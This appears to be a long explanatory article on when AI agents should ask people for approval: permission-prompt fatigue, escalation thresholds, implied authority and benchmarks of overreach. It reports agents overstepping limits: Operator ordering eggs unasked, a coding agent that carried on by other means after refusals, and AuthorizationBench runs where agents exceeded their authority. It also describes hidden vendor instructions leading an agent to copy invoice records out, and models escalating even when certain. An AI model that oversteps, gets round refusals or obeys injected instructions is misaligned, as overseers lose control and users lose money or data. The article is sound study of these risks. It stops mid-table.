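Neither figure shows that people approve carelessly. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97. Measuring what reviewers miss requires showing them requests they should refuse.

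Anthropic paid for a test of whether people refuse dangerous permission prompts, using 1,053 professional testers. During a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point.

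The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most prompts with a model that reviews actions. But users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's data. Plans may be easier to judge than single commands, although users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

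For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

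In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners also said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. An operator could therefore use ask rules for such actions and let harmless ones run, so that prompts remain unusual enough to notice.

How well an ask rule protects a company depends on the judgment of the person who answers the prompt. The software can reliably hold a $50,000 payment until someone approves it, but if that person approves every payment, the rule delays bad payments without preventing them. To judge how much protection the rule provides, an operator needs to know how often people refuse the requests they should refuse, rather than how many requests reach them.

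### What the reviewer can see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the actions ran under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining its effect on the files, so even an attentive reviewer may not have had enough information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't be used to estimate how often review works.

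A reviewer may also need to know what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. The user can recognize the problem only if she knows where the file's contents came from.

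The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom used one kind to judge six safe and six unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact inputs reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth prompt combined the same facts as the log into a statement of what the action would do, and volunteers who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

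Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of combining it is less certain, with an adjusted estimate of 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals and an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Compared with the conventional prompt, the fullest prompt increased the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and reduced approval of safe requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. The study was small and exploratory, and the volunteers were unpaid.

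In the hotel case, a prompt that showed only the hotel and the $280 price would hide the mistake. A better prompt would show the booking dates next to the conference dates and mark the room as non-refundable, but the employee would still have to read it.

### Fewer decisions and clearer refusals

Operators can also reduce the number of decisions that reach people. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the software could offer her a rule that allows those messages but still requires approval for new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadline pressure rather than a settled preference. Under Yan's proposal, the user would have to confirm the new rule, but this step helps only if she reads the rule more carefully than the prompts that led to it.

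A never rule needs no attention once someone has written it, but it can also block necessary actions. In Yan's study, never rules stopped 31 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones. For actions that people can undo, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. An agent could book a refundable room this way, and the employee would need to act only if she noticed a problem.

When a person refuses a request, the agent may look for another way to finish the task. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by other means. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

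The difference would matter if the employee refused the $520 room. She might object to that hotel, or she might want the total to stay under $500. An agent that took her refusal to cover only that one charge could try two charges of $260 instead. Claude Code lets a user attach a comment to a refusal, and the model receives it as the reason. If the employee wrote that the whole stay must cost less than $500, the agent would know not to split the charge, but her comment alone wouldn't enforce the limit.

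## How a model learns when to pause before acting

Approval rules hold only the bookings they were written to cover. Suppose the company in the hotel case lets its agent book any room under $500 without approval. The agent finds the $280 non-refundable room but isn't certain that the dates match the conference. No rule requires the employee's approval for this booking, so she will hear about it in time only if the model decides to ask her.

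During training, a model learns a threshold for when to pause before acting. Developers write down how they want the model to behave, turn that description into examples and scores, and adjust the model to fit them better.

### What OpenAI asks its agents to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) builds its guidance for agents around a scope agreed with the user, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks an agent to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account, but doesn't name a budget. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a plan with a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether it should go ahead.

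After that one question, the agent can book the flights, the hotel and the transfers without asking about each. But it must stay within the plan even if going beyond it would be in the user's best interest. If the only suitable flights bring the total to $4,100, the agent has to ask again, even though most users would probably agree. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the new version keeps both the $4,000 example and the strict limit.

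OpenAI wants the model to keep side effects small and reversible, and to prefer actions it can reverse itself over ones the user would have to reverse. So a hotel room that the agent can cancel online is better than one the user would have to cancel by phone, even if both are refundable.

In another example, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete six months of promotional emails. Although the request is clear and she has the authority to make it, OpenAI wants the agent to show her the list of newsletters first and suggest archiving the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving makes a mistake easy to undo, so the agent no longer needs her to check every email. Similarly, an agent booking a hotel can look for a refundable room before it asks about a non-refundable one.

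OpenAI also warns against making users confirm trivial actions. The model should assume that a user has ordinary preferences and fill in minor details itself, but be more cautious when a misunderstanding could have irreversible consequences. These instructions can conflict, and OpenAI leaves the model to decide which details are minor.

Before the 2026 revision, the guidance on side effects was a root-level rule, which developers and users could not override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle, which they can override explicitly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the change but passes on an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

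A related rule, which stays at root level, requires the model to treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Without this rule, a model might spend freely when it believes it is in a simulation, and its test results would poorly predict how it handles real money.

### Examples in which the limit isn't enough

OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it revised the spec because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Several of the new examples pair a limit with a fact that the limit doesn't cover.

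In an example that Clubic describes, an agent is allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. One month, the supplier's bank details change. The payment is still within the limit, but the agent must stop, because people who impersonate suppliers often begin by asking for such a change.

In another example, a user asks an agent to order chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant if it costs less than $20. An old order confirmation in the agent's context mentions a severe peanut allergy. According to thezvi, OpenAI wants the agent to choose a restaurant and then ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without asking would be wrong even at $12, because the danger doesn't depend on the price. OpenAI also rejects adding the note without asking, since the user never told the agent about the allergy directly.

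The reason behind an instruction can also affect whether an agent should pause. Clubic describes a user who has told the agent to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate lava cake, the agent should check once, then order it if they confirm. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, the agent should order them without checking. A rule that required approval for all desserts would treat the two orders alike.

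However, a forceful instruction doesn't extend the agent's authority. For example, a user might tell an agent to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the agent might learn that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. The agent must not invent a death in the family. It has to tell the user that it failed and ask whether they are willing to pay.

thezvi objects that many of the new examples have answers that are too obvious to teach a model, or a reader, how to handle difficult cases. This matters for a learned threshold. Almost anyone would pause over new bank details or a severe allergy. A model could handle both correctly and still have no guidance on whether to ask about a $280 room when the dates are probably right. Developers can place a threshold more precisely with pairs of similar cases on either side of it, and the lava cake and the cupcakes come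 closer to that than the other examples do.

### From examples and scores to a threshold

Supervised fine-tuning is one way to train on examples. The model receives a situation along with a good response, and the training program adjusts the model to make that response more likely. After enough examples in which the agent stops because bank details have changed, the model will tend to stop in that situation and, if training goes well, in similar ones.

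In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores imply a threshold for acting without asking, even if the developer didn't intend one. Suppose a correct booking earns 1 point, a wrong booking earns 0, and asking first earns 0.9. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 points from booking, so it does better by asking. Booking is better only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

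Small changes to the scores can greatly change when the model asks. If asking earns nothing because only completed bookings count, the model maximizes its score by never asking. If a wrong booking instead loses 9 points and asking still earns 0.9, the model should book only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. Real training is much more complex than this invented example, but the same problem can arise there. A developer who rewards finished tasks but not useful questions will train the model to stop asking them.

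OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect its revised Model Spec, and the company is exploring new training methods to help them internalize it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Operators therefore have to test a particular model to find out when it pauses before acting, because the Model Spec only describes what OpenAI is aiming for.

### When a question is worth its cost

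An operator needs a standard for judging whether a model stops in the right places. A simple one from decision theory uses three quantities: the loss *c* from asking a person, the loss *L* if the agent acts and is wrong, and the probability *p* that the agent is right.

If the agent asks, the principal pays *c*. If it acts, the principal loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, for an average loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

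*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives the rule for asking:

escalate when *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose reviewing a booking takes $3 worth of the employee's time. If the booking is wrong, the non-refundable room costs the company $280, and the refundable room costs $10 to undo.

| | Non-refundable room | Refundable room |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $280 | $520 |
| Loss if the booking is wrong | $280 | $10 |
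| Confidence needed to book without asking | 98.9% | 70% |
| Average loss from booking at 95% confidence | $14.00 | $0.50 |

An agent that is 95% sure of the dates should ask about them before booking the cheaper room, because the question costs $3 and avoids an average loss of $14. It should book the more expensive room without asking, because there the question costs six times as much as the average loss. Under the $500 card cap, the agent would instead book the cheaper room without asking and pause before booking the more expensive one.

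The rule doesn't override the cap, though. It compares the harm of a mistake with the inconvenience of a question, and doesn't determine whether the company has authorized the agent to spend $520. Under OpenAI's guidance on scope, the agent would still have to ask for a higher limit, even if it was sure of the dates.

Under the rule, an agent never asks when a mistake would cost less than the question. If it can lose at most $2, it shouldn't use $3 of someone's time to avoid the loss, even if it is only guessing. As the stakes rise, the confidence it needs to act without asking approaches 100% but never reaches it. For a possible loss of $28,000 and the same $3 review, it needs to be 99.99% confident.

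### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that the agent knows both costs, but both are less certain than they look. Asking costs about $3 if it takes three minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour. It could cost far more if she is on a long flight and the room might sell out before she lands. If asking costs $30, the threshold for the non-refundable room falls to 89.3%. The loss from booking the wrong dates can also exceed the room's price. If the company has to pay $150 extra for a last-minute replacement, it loses $430, and the threshold with a $3 cost of asking rises to 99.3%.

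The rule also assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as it expects to be. A calibrated agent will be wrong on about one in 90 of the bookings it makes at 98.9% confidence. An operator would need hundreds of similar bookings to tell such an agent from one that is wrong three times as often.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold when an agent's estimates are always too high by the same amount. If the hotel agent overestimates its chance of being right by 5 percentage points, it will book the non-refundable room whenever the true chance is at least 93.9%. At 93.9%, it accepts an average loss of $17 to avoid a $3 question. The same error matters much less for the refundable room, where the agent accepts an average loss of at most $3.50 to save the $3.

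The third assumption is that the person who reviews the booking gets it right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), an independent researcher's study of agents that hand difficult work to a stronger model, drops this assumption. If the stronger model is right with probability *q*, the agent hands over the work when its own chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold for the non-refundable room would be 93.9% instead of 98.9%. An agent that is 96% likely to be right would do worse by handing over the decision.

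That formula fits a reviewer who redoes the work. But an employee who only approves or refuses the agent's proposal can't turn a correct booking into a wrong one by approving it. If she approves every correct booking but catches only a fraction *r* of the wrong ones, asking saves *r*(1 − *p*)*L* on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*rL*). For the non-refundable room, the threshold falls from 98.9% to 97.9% if she catches half of the wrong bookings, and to 92.1% if she catches only 13.6%, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's study.

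For the refundable room, the second reviewer isn't worth asking, because she would save the company at most $1.36 on average and her time costs $3. Inattentive reviewers therefore also give the agent less reason to ask.

Shaikh also considers gathering more evidence before deciding. The hotel agent could open the conference website again and compare the dates, which might settle the matter for a fraction of a cent. An agent that only compares booking now with asking now would miss this option. Shaikh shows that the best policy is still a threshold, but the threshold changes as fewer steps remain.

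In Shaikh's analysis, how much worse a bad policy performs depends mainly on how well the agent estimates its own chance of success. A better decision rule can't make up for an agent that is confidently wrong. Shaikh tested parts of the theory in simulations and then on a pair of small coding models, confirming two of three predictions made in advance. In particular, handing over a problem midway gave better results for the same cost than waiting for a complete answer. The test used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show that the changing threshold works better in practice.

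### Eight models with different thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured when eight language models stop, using a larger and a smaller model from each of four families. They took the test decisions from large collections of human choices. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

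In each test, the model first made a prediction, usually with a hint about how reliable it was likely to be, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model then saw its own prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate to a person. The researchers compared hints with different percentages to see how the model's choice changed with its chance of being right. They used 250 scenarios for each condition in the main tests.

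All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, so they responded to the risk of error. But they differed greatly in how much risk they accepted. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The asking rule converts each threshold into the loss that would justify it if a review cost $3.

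| Model | Implicit threshold | Loss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $16 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $20 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more often than not even if it were certain to be right. With any of the other six thresholds, the hotel agent would book the $280 room too readily, since even Llama 4 Maverick's threshold suits a loss of only $38. With GPT-5-mini's or Qwen3.5-9B's, it would also book the refundable room too readily. With any threshold except those two, it would ask about the refundable room too often.

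The comparison is hypothetical because nobody told the models what a mistake or a review would cost, so none of the thresholds was wrong. The single-number thresholds also simplify the results, since some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, but went up and down.

Model size did not consistently predict caution. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, while the larger GPT-5 model's was 38 points lower. An operator that switches to a bigger model from the same developer could therefore get an agent that asks much more or much less often, even with the same instructions and card limit.

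In a separate test, six of the models had to predict whom an autonomous car should save in an unavoidable accident. They escalated between 68% and 98% of the time with a hint, and the hint made little difference. Even Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models least likely to escalate in the main tests, escalated most of these decisions. So the models don't apply one fixed threshold. But these dilemmas both involve deaths and lack an agreed answer, and the test can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers attribute the caution to the lack of an agreed answer, but a booking agent also needs to respond to the size of the loss.

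### How well models judge their own accuracy

Outside an experiment, an agent rarely gets a hint about how likely it is to be right, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju repeated the tests without hints. If a model escalated as often as it had with a 90% hint, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy and compared that with its actual accuracy.

The 304 comparisons each covered one model and one group of cases, such as applicants with high credit scores. The models were overconfident in 201 of them, or 66%. The models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%, while their inferred estimates of it ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B.

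An average can hide large errors on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but the estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. An operator that checked only the average would expect sensible escalation, but the agent would escalate loan decisions it could handle and fail to escalate comments it misjudged.

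Overconfident models weren't always quick to act. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy but still escalated readily because its threshold for acting was so high. GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy in most groups but acted anyway. How often an agent asks is therefore not enough to tell whether it is unsure of itself or merely cautious. A cautious agent needs a lower threshold, while an unsure one needs better evidence about its own accuracy.

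A weakness of the method is that it infers confidence from behavior. A model might escalate more without a hint only because the prompt contains less information, and the researchers would count this as lower confidence. The 66% figure suggests that overconfidence was common among these models on these tasks, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for bookings.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

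If a model's threshold is wrong because it doesn't know the costs, an operator could try stating them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. Under the asking rule, the threshold should be 75%. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when its stated accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above. They also tested whether letting the models reason longer before deciding helped.

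| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions rose by almost 17 percentage points when it was told the costs and could reason about them. Telling it the costs without letting it reason barely helped. Reasoning alone didn't help, because the model made better predictions but also escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out.

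GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points when the researchers stated the costs, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI doesn't let users turn the model's reasoning off entirely, so the model may have done some of the necessary calculation anyway. It too did best with both changes, but still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

For the hotel agent, this suggests writing the costs into its instructions ("a wrong non-refundable booking costs us its full price, a question costs $3") and letting it reason before it books. The evidence is thin because it comes from two models and one cost ratio, and the tests with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition. The hotel's ratio, 93 to 1, is also far more extreme than the one tested, so a small error in the agent's confidence would matter more.

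### Training a model to do the calculation

Fine-tuning gave much better results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples that applied the asking rule. Each example showed how to subtract the accuracy given in the hint from 100% to get the error rate, multiply this by the cost ratio, and check whether the result was more than 1. With a hint of 91% and a ratio of 20, the expected cost of acting is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 times the cost of a review, so the model should escalate.

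The researchers trained the model on hotel cancellations, loans and toxic comments, using cost ratios from 2 to 50, and kept the film choices out of training to use as a test. The trained model made the right decision every time on the films. They tested each of the four tasks with three ways of stating the costs, one of them in dollars. The model scored 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and cost statement, and 98.3% in the other. This is good evidence that it had learned a general procedure instead of memorizing when to escalate on each task.

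But the model had learned to use an accuracy figure without learning how to find one. When the researchers removed the hint, its share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. It still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85% that was too optimistic. This did little harm when the cost ratio was so high or low that any plausible figure led to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the exact figure mattered, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

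The hotel agent is in the second situation, because its booking page won't show that bookings like this one are right 96% of the time. An operator could supply such a figure from its own records, for example by counting how often employees corrected the agent's past bookings. This would work best for frequent, similar purchases and poorly for unusual ones, where the agent is more likely to need help.

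None of these tests involved purchases. Even in the hotel task, the models predicted what a guest would do rather than booking a room. Each decision had two possible answers and fixed penalties, while an agent choosing a hotel can also look for a refundable rate, check the dates again or ask about only one detail. The eight models included no OpenAI flagship and no models from Anthropic or Google, so their thresholds can't be assumed to match those of the strongest current agents.

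The tests also made one part of the task easier than it is in practice, because the researchers asked the model after every prediction whether to act or escalate. An agent partway through a booking isn't asked this, so it has to notice for itself that its next click will spend money the company can't get back.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recommend that organizations measure a model's escalation behavior before they deploy it. A company could adapt their method by giving its agent a set of trial bookings, some with wrong dates, and recording which ones it asks about. To see whether the agent responds to stakes as well as uncertainty, the company could offer the same booking at refundable and non-refundable rates. It would need to repeat the trial whenever it changed the model.

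## What an agent should do when no limit is stated

An operator can use trial bookings to see when a model pauses, but they don't settle when it should pause, which is hardest to decide when nobody has set a limit. Suppose the company removes the $500 cap from the card and gives the card to its agent, with no instruction except to find a room near the venue. The agent finds the non-refundable room for $280, the refundable one for $520, and a refundable suite for $1,900.

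The company would object to the suite, so an unstated limit exists. The agent has to work out where that limit is and whether "find" allows it to book at all.

### Where an unstated limit can come from

When no limit is stated, an agent can often infer one from the wording of the task. "Find something" is a narrower request than "book something", and "something near the venue" suggests booking one room, not rooms at three hotels as a precaution. A request for "somewhere nice for our keynote speaker" would raise the acceptable price without specifying it.

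An agent can estimate a limit from the principal's past choices. If the company's last five conference hotels cost between $190 and $310, the $280 room looks ordinary, but the agent would need a reason to book the $520 one. Past choices can be a poor guide, though, because the company may have cut its travel budget since then, or the earlier conferences may have been in cheaper cities.

The operator's line of business matters too. A travel firm's agent for arranging trips has more reason to think it may pay for a hotel room than a publisher's agent for answering questions about its magazines.

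Custom covers things that nobody would think to mention. For example, business travelers usually take a standard room, pay the local tax and don't charge a massage to the company.

These clues can conflict. In a busy conference week, every room near the venue may cost more than the company has ever paid. The company's past spending is then a reason not to book, even though people customarily pay what conference hotels charge.

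### Implied authority in agency law

People who act on behalf of others face the same problem, and agency law has a test for it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct express or imply, as well as acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Lawyers use the term "implied authority" for the part the principal didn't spell out. An employee whose boss sends her to book a hotel can pay the local tax and leave a deposit without asking, because she can't book the room otherwise.

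The test is what the agent reasonably believes at the moment of acting. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent must read the instructions as a reasonable person in the same position and with the same knowledge would. An employee who knows that her boss calls anything over $300 extravagant can't rely on a stranger's idea of a reasonable price. If she learns that the conference has been cancelled, she no longer has authority to book, even if nobody has withdrawn the request.

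In the hotel case, giving the agent a card for the errand is conduct that suggests permission to pay, so it supports reading "find" as "find and book", but nothing supports booking the suite. The Restatement's commentary also treats an act's consequences for the principal as a reason to doubt that the principal authorized it, even when the instructions leave room for discretion. So the more a purchase could cost the company, the less safely the agent can assume permission that the instructions don't state.

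Even when the agent exceeds an implied limit, the hotel can usually hold the company to the booking if the company's own conduct led the hotel to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The implied limit then matters mainly between the company and whoever provided the agent.

The Restatement also regards computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents, so its test applies to a language model only by analogy. The test describes a good way to read a request, but the model has no legal duty to follow it.

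### Why silence is unavoidable

The company could write a longer travel policy, but it still wouldn't cover every case. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare the goals people give to AI systems with contracts. Economists have long argued that contracts can't cover everything, because the parties don't foresee every situation, describing the ones they do foresee takes time, and a court may be unable to verify whether some of them occurred.

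Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same job would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she knows these implied terms apply and that she would be blamed for the damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to learn and apply such terms, since better drafting alone won't supply them.

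One difficulty is that the worker has reason to avoid the vase both because she knows the norm and because she may lose her job if she ignores it. A language model may have learned as much about hotels as she has, but it doesn't lose money or a job if it overspends. It will keep to the implied term only if training has made it do so.

Contract law also shows that a gap can have more than one sensible default. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguish defaults that most parties would have chosen from defaults that parties will want to avoid by stating what they want. US sales law has both kinds. A court can supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. Ayres and Gertner explain that a court can look up a market price, while the parties can state a quantity much more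 easily than a court could discover it.

An agent could treat silence in the same two ways. It can choose a hotel room by looking up what a standard one near the venue costs, but it can't look up whether the company wants travel insurance, which the company could easily have told it.

### A missing detail or a new operation

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that operate phones. The researchers trained a small model to check each action before the agent takes it. Under their rules, information that the agent finds during a task can fill in a missing detail but can't authorize another operation.

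In their example, a user asks an agent to find the address of her hotel reservation and add it to tomorrow's calendar event. She hasn't given the address, so the agent fills in that missing detail from the booking confirmation. If the same confirmation tells the agent to forward her itinerary to an outside address, the agent must refuse because she didn't ask for that. Broad permission doesn't remove this limit. "Do what Ella tells you" doesn't authorize a transfer to Ella's account, but a request to pay Ella up to a stated amount does.

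The checking model keeps a running record that separates what the user has authorized from instructions that came from elsewhere. To test whether the record matters, the researchers used 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorized and one not. A version of the model with the full record judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs. Without the record of authorization, it did so in 7. The sample is small and the unauthorized actions came from simulated attacks, but the result fits the legal test, because the action itself doesn't show whether anyone permitted it.

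In the hotel case, the choice of room is a missing detail, while travel insurance, an airport transfer and a loyalty membership are new operations. The distinction is less clear for some items, such as breakfast, which is a detail if it comes with the room but a new operation if it has to be bought separately.

The distinction between filling a gap and adding an operation also doesn't account for how much the agent spends. The $1,900 suite fills the same gap as the $280 room, so an agent that only checked whether it was adding an operation would treat them the same.

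A purchase from 2025 shows both problems. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator ordered a dozen through his Instacart account for about $31, including delivery and other charges. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything and had set no budget. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before a purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

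A spending cap would probably not have helped, since few people would set one below $31 for groceries. Reading the request narrowly would have helped, because a request to find something didn't include buying it. The hotel agent has better grounds to book, since the company gave it a card for this errand. Fowler's agent already had access to his account, which is weak evidence of permission to spend from it.

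### Testing the possible defaults

An operator can choose among several defaults for an agent with no stated limit. If the agent isn't certain of the conference dates, these defaults give different results for the three rooms.

| Default | $280, non-refundable | $520, refundable | $1,900 suite, refundable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as no permission | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Apply a platform cap of $300 | Book | Refuse | Refuse |
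| Ask once for a budget, and hear "$600" | Book | Book | Refuse |
| Prefer what can be undone | Avoid | Book | Allow |
| Act as a reasonable assistant would | Check the dates, then book or ask | Book if cheaper rooms don't suit | Ask or rule out |

A rule that silence means no permission would have stopped the egg order. In the hotel case, the agent would return a list and the employee would choose. That would take her a few minutes, and she might lose the room if she is slow to answer. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from choosing between a double bed and two singles, so it is usable only with the distinction between details and operations.

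A platform cap is a default that the agent's provider sets for customers who haven't set their own cap. It limits the damage if a customer forgets to set one. But it misses the same problems as the company's old $500 cap, and the provider knows less about the company than the company does.

Asking for a budget interrupts the user only once, and it is close to what OpenAI wants from an agent that books a business trip. The answer would rule out an expensive suite but leave the dates unresolved. The agent would do better to propose a complete booking, with the hotel, dates, price and refund terms, so that one reply settles the details most likely to matter. Asking doesn't work when nobody is available to answer.

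Preferring what can be undone sounds cautious, but it has a price. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of the dates and both cheaper rooms would otherwise suit. If the dates are right, the refundable room costs $240 more. If they are wrong, it saves $270, because cancelling costs $10 and the other room would be a $280 loss. The average extra cost of choosing the refundable room is

0.95 × $240 − 0.05 × $270 = $214.50.

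The refundable room costs less on average only if the agent is more than 47% likely to have the wrong dates. A $3 question is a much better way to deal with the doubt. The refundable room is still useful if the hotel is filling up, because the agent can hold it for $10 while it waits for an answer about the cheaper room.

Being able to undo an action doesn't authorize it, either. *MobileGrail* counts deleting a photo without authorization as a violation even if the user can recover the photo from the trash. By the same reasoning, booking the suite is overreach even though the company could cancel it. The company also might not notice the booking until the cancellation period had passed.

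The rule closest to the legal test is that the agent should act as a reasonable assistant would. That assistant would check the conference website, compare prices with the company's earlier trips and book the $280 room if the dates matched. If only the $520 room remained, one reasonable assistant might book it and another might ask first. A court can tolerate that variation because it judges one case afterwards, but a company that runs the agent hundreds of times has to accept it before knowing what the agent will choose each time.

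The right default depends on what the request leaves out. If it doesn't mention an operation, such as buying insurance, the safest reading is that the agent is not allowed to do it. If it leaves out a detail, the agent can make an ordinary choice from what it knows, but should ask once if the choice would be unusually expensive or hard to undo. Under these defaults, the agent would not have bought the eggs, and it could book the $280 room after confirming the dates. They work only if the model can tell an operation from a detail and an ordinary price from an unusual one.

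### How often agents overstep an unstated limit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether models can stay within what a user has asked for. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent went further than that. In a typical situation, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them itself.

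For each case, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the user's authority. The agent saw only the instruction and its working environment. The researchers then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, shopping and finance.

There were 14 kinds of pressure. Several involved the same clues an agent would use to infer a limit: a vague instruction, an outdated instruction, a standing setting that conflicts with the current request, or an unwritten norm that has shifted. Two kinds were malicious, such as a document with hidden instructions for the agent.

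The test environment didn't block overreach, but it gave the agent a permitted way to finish each task. The agent could also contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused anything outside the task but never volunteered a warning.

Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Overreach was about as common in runs where the agent completed the task, at 19.1%.

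The main comparisons appear below. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Comparison | Overreach rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|
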